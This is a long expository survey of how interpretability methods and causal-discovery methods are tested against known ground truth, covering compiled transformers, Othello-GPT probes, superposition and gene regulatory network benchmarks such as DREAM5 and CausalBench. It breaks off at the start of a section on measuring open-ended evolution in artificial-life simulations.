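*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. For each item in its input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information between items, while MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each item separately.

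Their main example calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input x a c x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program has three lines:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

It marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. Then, for each position, it selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks.

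In the compiled network, each letter's list has 14 numbers. Twelve of them encode the input, including the letter and its position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. An MLP layer fills in `is_x`. An attention layer then carries out the other two lines by giving every position a score, which is 100 if the program selects the position and 0 if it does not. A marker at the start of the sequence gets 50, so it matters only when the program selects nothing else. The layer converts the scores into shares of attention by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For the letter c, this gives:

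| | Start marker | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Share of attention | about 0 | about 1/3 | about 1/3 | about 1/3 | about 0 |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The layer multiplies each share by `is_x` and adds the results, which gives 1/3. The network also has an attention layer at the beginning and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing, because the compiler always alternates the two types.

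### Scoring a method that looks for circuits

A circuit is the set of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces the signal at each connection with the network's signal for a different input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

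The x-counting network has six parts: the input, four layers and the output. Each part can send signals to every later one, so there are 15 possible connections. The program needs only four:

- from the input to the first MLP layer, to carry the letters
- from the input to the second attention layer, to carry the positions
- from the first MLP layer to the second attention layer, to carry `is_x`
- from the second attention layer to the output, to carry the answer

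Suppose a method returns three of the four connections that the program uses and one of the eleven that it does not. It has found 75% of the true connections and wrongly included about 9% of the others. A lower threshold would keep more connections of both kinds. Researchers therefore try many thresholds, plot one percentage against the other, and measure the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. Real tests work the same way but divide the layers into smaller parts.

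ACDC did badly on the x-counting network when it replaced activations with those from other inputs, but it recovered the circuit perfectly at every threshold when it replaced them with zeros. A likely reason is that the positional encodings are the same in every input, so swapping them changes nothing and ACDC discards a connection that the circuit requires.

Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. For the task of completing a date with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which the earlier analysis had also found. This agreement is encouraging, but the people who traced those circuits may have missed parts or included irrelevant ones. For another well-known GPT-2 circuit, later measurements showed that some parts of the model outside the circuit affected the output more than some parts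 inside it.

### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and every variable has its own place in the residual stream. A reader who knows the labels can follow the computation by looking at the numbers. Trained networks are much less orderly, so Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on a compiled network as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

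One attempt to make compiled networks more realistic was to train them to compress the residual stream into fewer numbers. After compression, a network that sorted a list still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The original network used a separate slot for each possible position in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The compressed network was more natural, but the program it was compiled from no longer described exactly how it worked.

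In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new networks to follow a known circuit, assigning each step of the circuit to a part of the network. During training, they ran the network on one input but replaced the output of an assigned part with what it would have produced for another input. They made the same swap in the circuit and adjusted the network until the two results agreed.

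An older version of this training ignored the unassigned parts, which could then interfere with the computation. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The assigned part computes this correctly, but two unassigned parts add x and −x to the output. These cancel out, so every test of the assigned part succeeds. For x = 1, the network gives the correct output, 5. But if an experimenter sets the first unassigned part to the value it has when x = 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such changes.

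Their collection contains 86 networks, and they used 16 for their main tests. In these, swapping the output of any one part outside the circuit changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and usually never. The weights also look natural. For the x-counting task, the distribution of weights in their network differed from that of an ordinarily trained network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network, on a measure where 0 means no difference.

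The known circuit does not explain everything these networks do. When Gupta and colleagues simultaneously replaced the output of every part outside the circuit with its average, none of the x-counting network's answers stayed within 0.05 of the original. About 84% stayed within 0.25, but that is a wide margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. The test is severe, because changing so many parts at once may push a network into states it never normally reaches.

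Replacing signals with zeros made ACDC perfect on compiled networks but was misleading on these trained networks. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, setting a typical part outside the circuit to zero changed the answer 75% of the time, although swapping or averaging its output had no effect. The training allows parts outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, and setting them to zero removes that constant. ACDC settings chosen on compiled networks would therefore have been a poor choice for trained ones.

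Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare ACDC with four other methods. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score for the other method, counting ties as half:

| Method | How it works | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | Learns which parts it can switch off | 74% |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Learns which connections it can switch off | 54% |
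| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect of every connection from gradients | 91% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Does the same with averaged gradients | 56% |

The difference between ACDC and the integrated-gradients method could be due to chance. But the larger set of reliable answers helped distinguish ACDC from subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues had been unable to do clearly.

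Ordinary edge attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until every check was passed perfectly. The method might do better on a network with normal gradients. Each network also performs only one small task, whereas a language model performs many at once.

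### Othello-GPT and the board

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of the squares played, such as A4 or H6, with no board, colours or rules.

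The network's first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It could not have memorised the games, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of just 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read something from a network's internal activity. Their probes had to say whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

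| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum) | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear (a small neural network) | 1.7% | 25.4% |

They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity until the probe gave a different colour for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. If its predictions had not changed, it would have averaged 2.68. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

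The conclusion about linear form turned out to be wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to say whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The two ways of describing a disc are related as follows:

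| | Disc is "mine" | Disc is "yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Black to move | Black | White |
| White to move | White | Black |

Write +1 for "mine", for black's turn and for a black disc, and −1 for their opposites. Then

colour = owner × turn

A linear probe can add the owner and the turn but cannot multiply them, so unlike a nonlinear probe, it cannot recover the colour from them. Li and colleagues had probed for colour because it is the natural way to describe an Othello board. But a network that predicts moves for both players can use the same rule on every turn if it represents discs as "mine" and "yours".

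This discovery also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity. This produced 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the older method. Erasing a disc produced 0.02 errors per board, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

Other researchers have found similar representations in different networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a one-layer transformer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model and found evidence that they represent the board.

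### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, because it has only eight layers, which run one after another. A game can have 60 moves, so the network cannot update the board after each one, as a person following the game would.

Nanda and colleagues found part of how the network tracks the board. The first attention layer collects the squares already played, which is enough to identify the empty ones, because discs can change colour but never leave the board. They also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use shortcuts when few squares are left, although changing its board representation late in the game still changed its moves.

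Later work on single neurons suggests that the network relies on many local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. The neuron applies this rule nowhere else on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, because a disc on B4 or C4 may still belong to the other player if the move captured discs in a different direction, but later layers correct the mistake.

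Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 of these patterns, and neurons in three of the later layers recognised about 75% of them almost perfectly. These findings do not rule out a more compact method operating alongside the local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for such neurons using decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Othello-GPT is still used as a test case, for example in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which is about detecting rule violations.

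The rules of Othello are the same everywhere on the board, so an answer key based on them would count the rule about A4 as wrong, even though it may accurately describe what the network does.

### Using board games to grade sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity using a few features from a large set. They are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested them on models trained on records of chess and Othello games. Researchers can list plausible features of these games in advance, such as "there is a knight on F3", and score an autoencoder by how well it recovers them. Karvonen and colleagues used such scores to show that a new training method produced better autoencoders.

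This is a better test than asking people whether the features look sensible, but the list describes the game rather than the network. If Karvonen and colleagues had listed black and white discs for Othello-GPT, they could have marked down an autoencoder that correctly found "mine" and "yours". An autoencoder that found the neuron's rule about A4 could also get no credit, because people would not think to list that rule.

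Othello-GPT also differs from language models in how many features are active at a time, which matters because sparse autoencoders assume that only a few are. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that in some layers of an Othello model with 128 numbers per token, nearly 128 features were active at once. In a language model with 512 numbers in the layer, 10 to 20 features were typically active. An autoencoder that does well on one of these models might therefore do badly on the other.

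### Finding structure in untrained networks

An interpretability method should not find a learned computation in an untrained network, so testing it on one is a useful check. Li and colleagues' linear probe read about 80% of squares correctly from the trained network, only slightly more than the 73% it read correctly from an untrained one. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves in the input. The nonlinear probe showed a much larger difference, with about 98% for the trained network against 75% for the untrained one.

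The choice of baseline needs care too. Nanda and colleagues report that a probe on an untrained network was right only about 35% of the time. That is suspiciously low, because always choosing the most common state for each square at each point in the game gave them 61.8%. Their main result of 99.6% is safe because it is far above both baselines, but a smaller effect could have looked convincing next to the 35%.

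Conmy and colleagues ran circuit-finding methods on networks whose weights they had reset. The task was to complete a repeated name, such as "Dursley" after "Durs". All the methods fitted the trained network better than the reset one. However, subnetwork probing and a method that ranks attention heads by importance could also improve their fit to the reset network, especially when they replaced signals with zeros. This suggests these two methods are more likely than ACDC to find circuits that do not exist.

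Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that false results of this kind are common. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 spots and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond.

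For their own demonstration, Méloux and colleagues used a BERT language model with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the network's activity. The probe did better than chance on sentences it had not seen, and several overall patterns in the activity correlated with the reviewers' opinions.

The probe was working properly, but its result does not show that BERT had worked out the reviewer's opinion. "Awful" and "wonderful" produce different activity even in a random network, and a probe can learn to use the difference. Méloux and colleagues also cite studies in which attribution maps looked plausible after researchers had randomised a network's weights, and in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly meaningful features in random transformers. Methods based on interventions have the same problem,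 because researchers have found circuits and matching high-level algorithms in random networks.

Their basic remedy is to apply the method to many copies of the network with random weights and accept a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and greatly shrank many of the remaining effects. Méloux and colleagues call it a very low bar, because a method can pass and still give the wrong explanation of a trained network. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same activity equally well. A network may also contain two parts that can each do the same job, so removing either one alone has no effect and both seem irrelevant.

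### Superposition, from toy models to language models

Compiled networks give each variable its own place, but a trained network may store several features in the same place. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, used very small networks to show how this can work. In the simplest case, a network has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number h and then recover them:

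h = x₁ − x₂

recovered x₁ = max(0, h)

recovered x₂ = max(0, −h)

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that stores two features in the same place fails only when both are present. If each is present half the time, independently of the other, this happens in a quarter of cases, and the network would do better to store just one of them. If each is present 1% of the time, it happens in one case in 10,000, so sharing causes very few errors. Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on rare features learn to share space this way, and can store many more features than they have places for.

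Lindner and colleagues found the same behaviour in a network that runs a multi-step program. They could compress the x-counting network's residual stream from 14 numbers to six without making it less accurate. When they compressed it to eight, the variables that matter most to the calculation largely stayed separate, the codes for the letters a, b and c disappeared, and the codes for the positions overlapped. This overlap does little harm because only one position code is active for any letter.

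These toy results seemed to explain why single neurons in language models were often hard to interpret, and they encouraged researchers to develop sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed features. Later evidence suggests that these researchers had underestimated neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and used these neurons to trace circuits directly.

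In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published the following month, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

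These findings contradict the expectation that most neurons in a language model would be mixtures too tangled to interpret, but they don't contradict the mathematics of the toy models. In the example above, a positive h means x₁ and a negative h means x₂, so Cammarata's way of counting would give each sign one clear meaning even though two features share the number. Anthropic's result is also roughly what the toy models predict, since features that seldom occur together can share space with little interference. The toy models showed that superposition is possible and when it helps a network, but they could not show how much of it the neurons of a large language model would contain.

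The new findings also concern neurons, whereas much of the work on superposition concerns the residual stream, which all layers share. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says MLP layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention. Balsam and Cammarata work for the same company, so their views are not independent.

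Even in MLP layers, a neuron with one job may be only one of many that contribute to a concept. Neurons without a single job could also matter when researchers trace a long computation. If 90% of neurons have one main job and a circuit contains 20 neurons chosen at random, the chance that all 20 have one main job is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

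## Recovering networks of causes: simulated data and living cells

When Jonas and Kording used Granger causality to find which regions of the 6502 influenced which, they could identify its mistakes because they had the chip's design. Biologists similarly measure how active each gene is under many conditions and try to work out which genes control which, but nobody has the complete design of a cell to check the answers against.

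### Why correlations are not enough

A cell copies an active gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), which it uses to make a protein. Some proteins, called transcription factors, raise or lower the activity of other genes. A gene regulatory network is a map of these influences, with an arrow from each transcription factor to every gene it controls directly. The data are a table of mRNA levels, with a column for each gene and a row for each experiment or cell.

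If gene A controls B and B controls C, the levels of A and C tend to be correlated even though A has no direct effect on C. If A controls both B and C, then B and C are correlated too. Correlation also doesn't show which gene influences the other, but interventions can. If switching off A changes C, but switching off C doesn't change A, then A influences C, though perhaps through B.

Checking every possible causal link in a real genome would take too many experiments, so developers usually test their methods on simulations. They draw a random network, give each link a strength, generate data from it, and compare the network the method infers with the true one. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) warns that the simulated data tend to fit the assumptions of whichever method the developer is proposing.

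### The DREAM5 challenge

*Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) reports a competition that used both simulated and living networks. The competition, DREAM5, was the fifth round of an annual series of challenges in systems biology. The organisers compared 35 methods, 29 from competing teams and six already in common use.

The organisers made the simulated data with the program GeneNetWeaver. The simulated network copied known interactions from the bacterium *E. coli*, with 10% random ones added, and had about 4,000 interactions among 1,643 genes. The real data came from *E. coli*, yeast and a second bacterium, *S. aureus*. The organisers left *S. aureus* out of the main scoring because biologists had confirmed too few of its interactions. They disguised the names of the genes and organisms so that nobody could look up the answers.

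Each method returned a ranked list of up to 100,000 pairs of a transcription factor and a gene. Going down each list, the organisers calculated precision (the share of predictions so far that were correct) and recall (the share of known interactions found so far). They plotted one against the other and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect list. On the simulated network, a random list would score about 0.01, because only about 4,000 of the 320,000 possible pairs were real interactions. They also calculated a ranking score, the chance that a known interaction ranks above a pair outside the answer key. A random list would score 0.5 on this measure.

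Haury, Mordelet and colleagues (2012), who entered a method called TIGRESS and describe it in a paper of the same name, list the scores of the top three teams:

| Method | Precision-recall area: simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast | Ranking score: simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.291 | 0.093 | 0.021 | 0.815 | 0.617 | 0.518 |
| ANOVerence | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.022 | 0.780 | 0.671 | 0.519 |
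| TIGRESS | 0.301 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.595 | 0.517 |

All three were useful on the simulated network, much weaker on *E. coli*, and hardly better than guessing on yeast.

GENIE3 won overall, mainly because of its score on the simulated network. The organisers scored each result by how unlikely it would be by chance, with each extra point meaning ten times less likely, and averaged the scores for the three networks. GENIE3 got 104.65 points for the simulated network, 14.79 for *E. coli* and 1.39 for yeast. ANOVerence came second overall with 53.98 for the simulated network, although it beat GENIE3 on both living organisms, with 45.88 for *E. coli* and 2.21 for yeast.

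Settings tuned on simulated data transferred to living cells no better than rankings did. After the challenge, Haury and colleagues tuned TIGRESS on the simulated network, raising its score there from 87.80 to 105.28. The new settings lowered its score from 4.41 to 3.25 on *E. coli* and from 1.08 to 0.46 on yeast. One setting limits how many transcription factors TIGRESS selects for a gene in each run. A limit of 2 worked best on the simulated network, but a limit of 100 worked much better on *E. coli* and yeast.

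Pooling the teams' predictions held up fairly well. Marbach and colleagues averaged the teams' ranks for each pair, and the combined list came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. Pooling helped because the methods made different mistakes. Methods based on regression usually left out the false arrow from A to C when A acts on C only through B, but they often missed that arrow when it was real. Methods based on correlation were better at finding the real arrow but tended to include the false one too.

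### How much of the drop the answer key explains

The answer key for the simulated network was complete, but the one for *E. coli* had only 2,066 well-established interactions. *Improving gene regulatory network inference and assessment* puts the full number at about 12,000, so the key may have contained only about one in six of the real interactions. If 60 of a method's first 100 predictions were correct and the key listed one in six of those, the method would get credit for only 10. The organisers reduced this problem by ignoring genes with no known interactions, but could not remove it.

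Marbach and colleagues also tested some of the unlisted predictions in the laboratory. They chose five transcription factors and 53 of their predicted target genes from the pooled list. For each factor, they added a chemical known to activate it and checked whether the genes responded in normal bacteria but not in bacteria without the factor. They found support for 23 of the 53 predictions (43%), all of which would have counted as wrong when scored against the key.

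At the cutoff used for the pooled network, about half of the predictions were in the key. If 43% of the others were also real, the true precision was about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43 ≈ 0.72, or 1.4 times the precision measured against the key. GENIE3's area under the precision-recall curve was about three times as large on the simulated network as on *E. coli*. This suggests that the incomplete key explains only part of the drop. The comparison is rough because five transcription factors are a small sample and their results varied widely, from no predictions supported to 10 of 12.

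The ranking score gives a stronger reason to think so, because missing entries barely affect it. Suppose a method's true score is 0.815, as GENIE3's was on the simulation, and a tenth of the pairs outside the key are real interactions that rank just as high as the listed ones. A listed interaction beats these half the time and the rest 81.5% of the time, so the measured score would be

0.9 × 0.815 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78

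GENIE3 scored 0.617 on *E. coli*. An incomplete answer key would produce this score only if the listed interactions were much harder to find than the unlisted ones. The listed ones are probably easier to find, because databases cover well-studied genes better.

The methods assume that a transcription factor's mRNA level is correlated with the mRNA levels of the genes it controls. Marbach and colleagues found that this was true in *E. coli* but not in yeast, probably because yeast cells do more of their regulation after making the mRNA. The yeast answer key was also less complete, but a better key would not have solved this problem, because the correlations were missing from the data.

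An answer key can also contain interactions that no method could find. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* examined the interactions that every set of predictions missed in five 100-gene networks from a DREAM challenge. Depending on the network, 56% to 86% of these interactions were impossible to infer from the data. The *E. coli* data had a similar gap, since none of the experiments tested the breakdown of the sugar rhamnose. None of the new predictions about the transcription factor that controls this breakdown held up in the laboratory.

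An answer key that is correct for one kind of cell may be wrong for another. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* found that the causal links between signalling proteins depend on the cells' biological background.

### Sorting by variance

Every causal link in a simulated network is known, but the simulated data can contain unintended clues to those links. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) reports this flaw in the random networks that researchers commonly use to test causal methods (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of arrows without loops).

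The smallest useful example is a chain, X → Y → Z, in which each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1:

X = noise₁

Y = X + noise₂

Z = Y + noise₃

Variances of independent quantities add, so X has a variance of 1, Y has 2 and Z has 3. Sorting the variables by variance therefore gives the causal order, X, Y, Z, without any knowledge of the causes. Ordinary regression then finds the arrows. Predicting Y from X gives a coefficient of 1, so there is an arrow from X to Y. Predicting Z from both X and Y gives coefficients of 0 for X and 1 for Y, so only Y has an arrow to Z. Reisach and colleagues call this procedure sortnregress.

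Larger simulations have the same pattern. Researchers often choose the strength of each arrow at random, with a size between 0.5 and 2. An arrow of strength w passes on w² times the variance of the cause, so two-thirds of the arrows make the effect vary more than the cause, even before the effect's own noise is added. Reisach and colleagues measured how often the variable at the end of a causal path has a higher variance than the one at the start. Chance would give 0.5. The average was above 0.94 in their simulations, but 0.57 in a real dataset on signalling proteins.

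Some methods that never explicitly sort anything still benefit. NOTEARS, a widely used one, looks for the loop-free network that leaves the smallest squared error when each variable is predicted from its direct causes. For the chain, three networks fit the correlations equally well, but their errors differ:

| Network | Error with original variances | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z (true) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 |
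| X ← Y → Z | 1/2 + 2 + 1 = 3.5 | 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 1/2 + 2/3 + 3 ≈ 4.17 | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1 ≈ 1.83 |

The three terms in each sum are the errors for the three variables, in causal order for the true network and in the order X, Y, Z for the others. A variable without a cause contributes its whole variance, so the smallest total comes from starting with the variable that varies least. In the last column, each variable is divided by its standard deviation, so all three have a variance of 1. The errors are then identical, so the method cannot distinguish the true network from the others.

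Reisach and colleagues ran this comparison on random networks of 10 to 50 variables. With the original variances, NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM, did very well, but sortnregress did about as well. After rescaling, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse, and sortnregress did no better than putting the variables in a random order. Methods that rely on correlations or tests of independence should perform the same after rescaling, because it doesn't affect correlations or independence.

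Using variance is legitimate if the researcher has good reason to believe that it increases from cause to effect. In real data, however, variance often depends on the choice of units. Recording X in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance in the example from 1 to 100, so sortnregress puts X last and reverses the arrow between X and Y. The problem remains even when the variables share units. Reisach and colleagues point out that a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target, but the second distance may well vary less than the first.

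Rescaling does not remove every clue, either, because it leaves correlations unchanged. In the chain, the correlation is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 between X and Y, and √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 between Y and Z. Correlations tend to rise along simulated chains because each variable inherits more variance than the one before, while the new noise stays about the same size. Reisach and colleagues did better than chance by guessing that the arrows point towards the stronger correlations.

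### Real interventions in single cells

CausalBench uses data from experiments on living cells instead of simulated data. Chevalley and colleagues used data from two cell lines, K562 and RPE1, with about 160,000 cells each. In most of the cells, biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene per cell. They targeted 622 different genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1. The remaining cells served as controls.

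Nobody knows the true network of these cells, so Chevalley and colleagues checked predictions against databases of known interactions and against held-back data from interventions on the cells. If a predicted arrow from gene A to gene B is correct, turning down A should change B. They measured how far the levels of B shifted and averaged this over all the predicted arrows. They also sampled pairs of genes that the method had left unconnected and counted how often turning down one changed the other. These intervention-based measures don't require knowing the true network, but they cannot distinguish a direct influence from one that passes through other genes.

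In CausalBench, methods that used interventions did no better than methods that used only the control cells, although in theory interventions should give a large advantage. For example, GIES extends an older method, GES, so that it can also learn from interventions, but it did not outperform GES on either cell line. Methods with no basis in causal theory also did well.

The methods failed partly because of computational limits. Most could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split them into groups and ran the methods on each group. A gene in one group could then be a hidden common cause of two genes in another, but many of the methods assume there are no hidden common causes.

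Sortnregress ranked first on RPE1 and third on K562. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that variance carries some information about causes in these cells, and that most methods fail to use it. But the measure may have favoured sortnregress, because a shift in B counts for more if B varies over a wide range, and sortnregress points its arrows towards genes that vary a lot. Repeating the scoring with every gene on the same scale would show how much of its success depended on these differences in scale.

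### Adding the difficulties of real cells

Real single-cell data have many problems at once, so it is impossible to tell from a poor result alone which one caused it. In *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) added the problems one at a time to a simulation of 25 genes. When scored without regard to the direction of the arrows, NOTEARS had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.992 with none of the problems present, and plain correlation had 0.811.

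One problem is dropout, in which the measurement misses an active gene and records a zero. When 80% of the readings were zeros, NOTEARS and correlation both scored 0.53, and GENIE3 lost 0.67 points. With sixteen hidden common causes, all six methods scored between 0.59 and 0.70. Feedback loops lowered scores much less. NOTEARS still scored 0.923, although it assumes there are none. The loops in the simulation were weaker than the other arrows, which may have limited their effect.

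These results fit the pattern in real cells, where causal methods seldom beat simple ones. But the simulation gave every gene the same amount of noise, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues do not mention rescaling the data, so variance may have helped the best methods. Their version of GES used variance to order the genes. Zeros and hidden causes also change the variances, so the causal methods may have lost their lead partly because variance no longer helped them.

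*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, November 2026) tests six methods on simulated and real cells. It scores their results on the simulated networks with a measure that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. On networks of 10 genes, two causal methods, AVICI (0.92) and DCDI (0.90), scored highest. Mean Difference, which only compares a gene's average level with and without each intervention, scored 0.80.

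Sprengel and Velten then added measurement noise that matched real single-cell data. AVICI and DCDI became much less accurate, while the accuracy of Mean Difference hardly changed. Mean Difference performed best on noisy networks of 40 genes.

The real data came from melanoma cells in which biologists had disabled one gene at a time. The true network for these cells is unknown, so Sprengel and Velten compared the methods' networks with one another. Across all 221 genes, the two most similar networks shared only 4.8% of the arrows found in either one. If each had 1,000 arrows, they would share about 92. With so little overlap, the networks cannot all be both accurate and nearly complete.

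Mean Difference again scored highest on most of the tests with real cells. Those tests favour it because they give higher scores to arrows from A to B when disabling A changes B, and Mean Difference uses the same kind of comparison to draw its arrows. It also did well when Sprengel and Velten measured the effects on proteins instead of mRNA, which makes its success a little more convincing.

When the true network is unknown, a method can also be judged by its predictions. *SCOUT* (2026) scores its causal method on simulated data by how many arrows it recovers, and on the melanoma data by how well the model predicts cells it was not trained on. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues caution that a model can predict the average effect of an intervention without identifying which genes act directly, so the two scores measure different things.

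### A leaked clue or a broken assumption

A method can do well in simulations and fail on cells for two different reasons. First, it may rely on an accidental clue in the simulated data, as NOTEARS did on the original chain, much as an image classifier can learn a watermark instead of the animal. Such a method fails when the units change, even if the real system is as simple as the simulated one. Second, the real system may break one of the method's assumptions. In yeast, the methods failed because the mRNA level of a transcription factor did not track the factor's effects.

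Rescaling the simulated data is an easy way to test whether a method depends on the variances, because its accuracy will collapse if it does. Haury and colleagues rescaled every gene to a variance of 1 before they ran TIGRESS. The tuned version still had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.320 on the simulated network, compared with 0.066 on *E. coli* and 0.020 on yeast. Differences in variance between genes therefore cannot explain why it did worse on the living cells, although a subtler clue, such as the pattern in the correlations, might have helped it on the simulation.

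Benchmark designers can deal with the variance clue by reporting how well the order of the variables by variance matches their causal order and always including sortnregress for comparison, as Reisach and colleagues recommend. A new method that cannot beat sortnregress has not been shown to find causes.

Broken assumptions usually require a different method or different data. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) presents a method for the whole-number counts that single-cell experiments produce, because most methods that use interventions assume continuous measurements. Such changes do not always work. Sprengel and Velten tried versions of DCDI that allow for counts or extra zeros, which handled simulated noise better than the original but still scored close to random on the melanoma data. For yeast, Marbach and colleagues suggest adding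 data on where transcription factors bind to DNA, since mRNA levels alone may not be enough to recover the network.

Biologists can also build a network with known causal links inside a living cell. In one earlier study, they built a five-gene network in yeast, which gave developers real measurements and a complete list of the true links. The test is small, since five genes have only 20 possible directed links between them, but a method's failure can't be explained by gaps in the list.

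## Measuring evolution in simulated worlds and in the fossil record

Unlike real gene networks, the simulated ones in the previous section did not evolve. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies life through simulations, build toy environments whose inhabitants evolve. The inhabitants copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for space or food. Researchers do not know in advance what the inhabitants will become.

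Researchers want to know whether a simulated world can keep producing useful innovations, as life on Earth seems to have done, or whether it runs out. Evolution that never runs out is called open-ended. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) proposed statistics for measuring evolution in both simulated worlds and the fossil record.

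### Three simulated worlds

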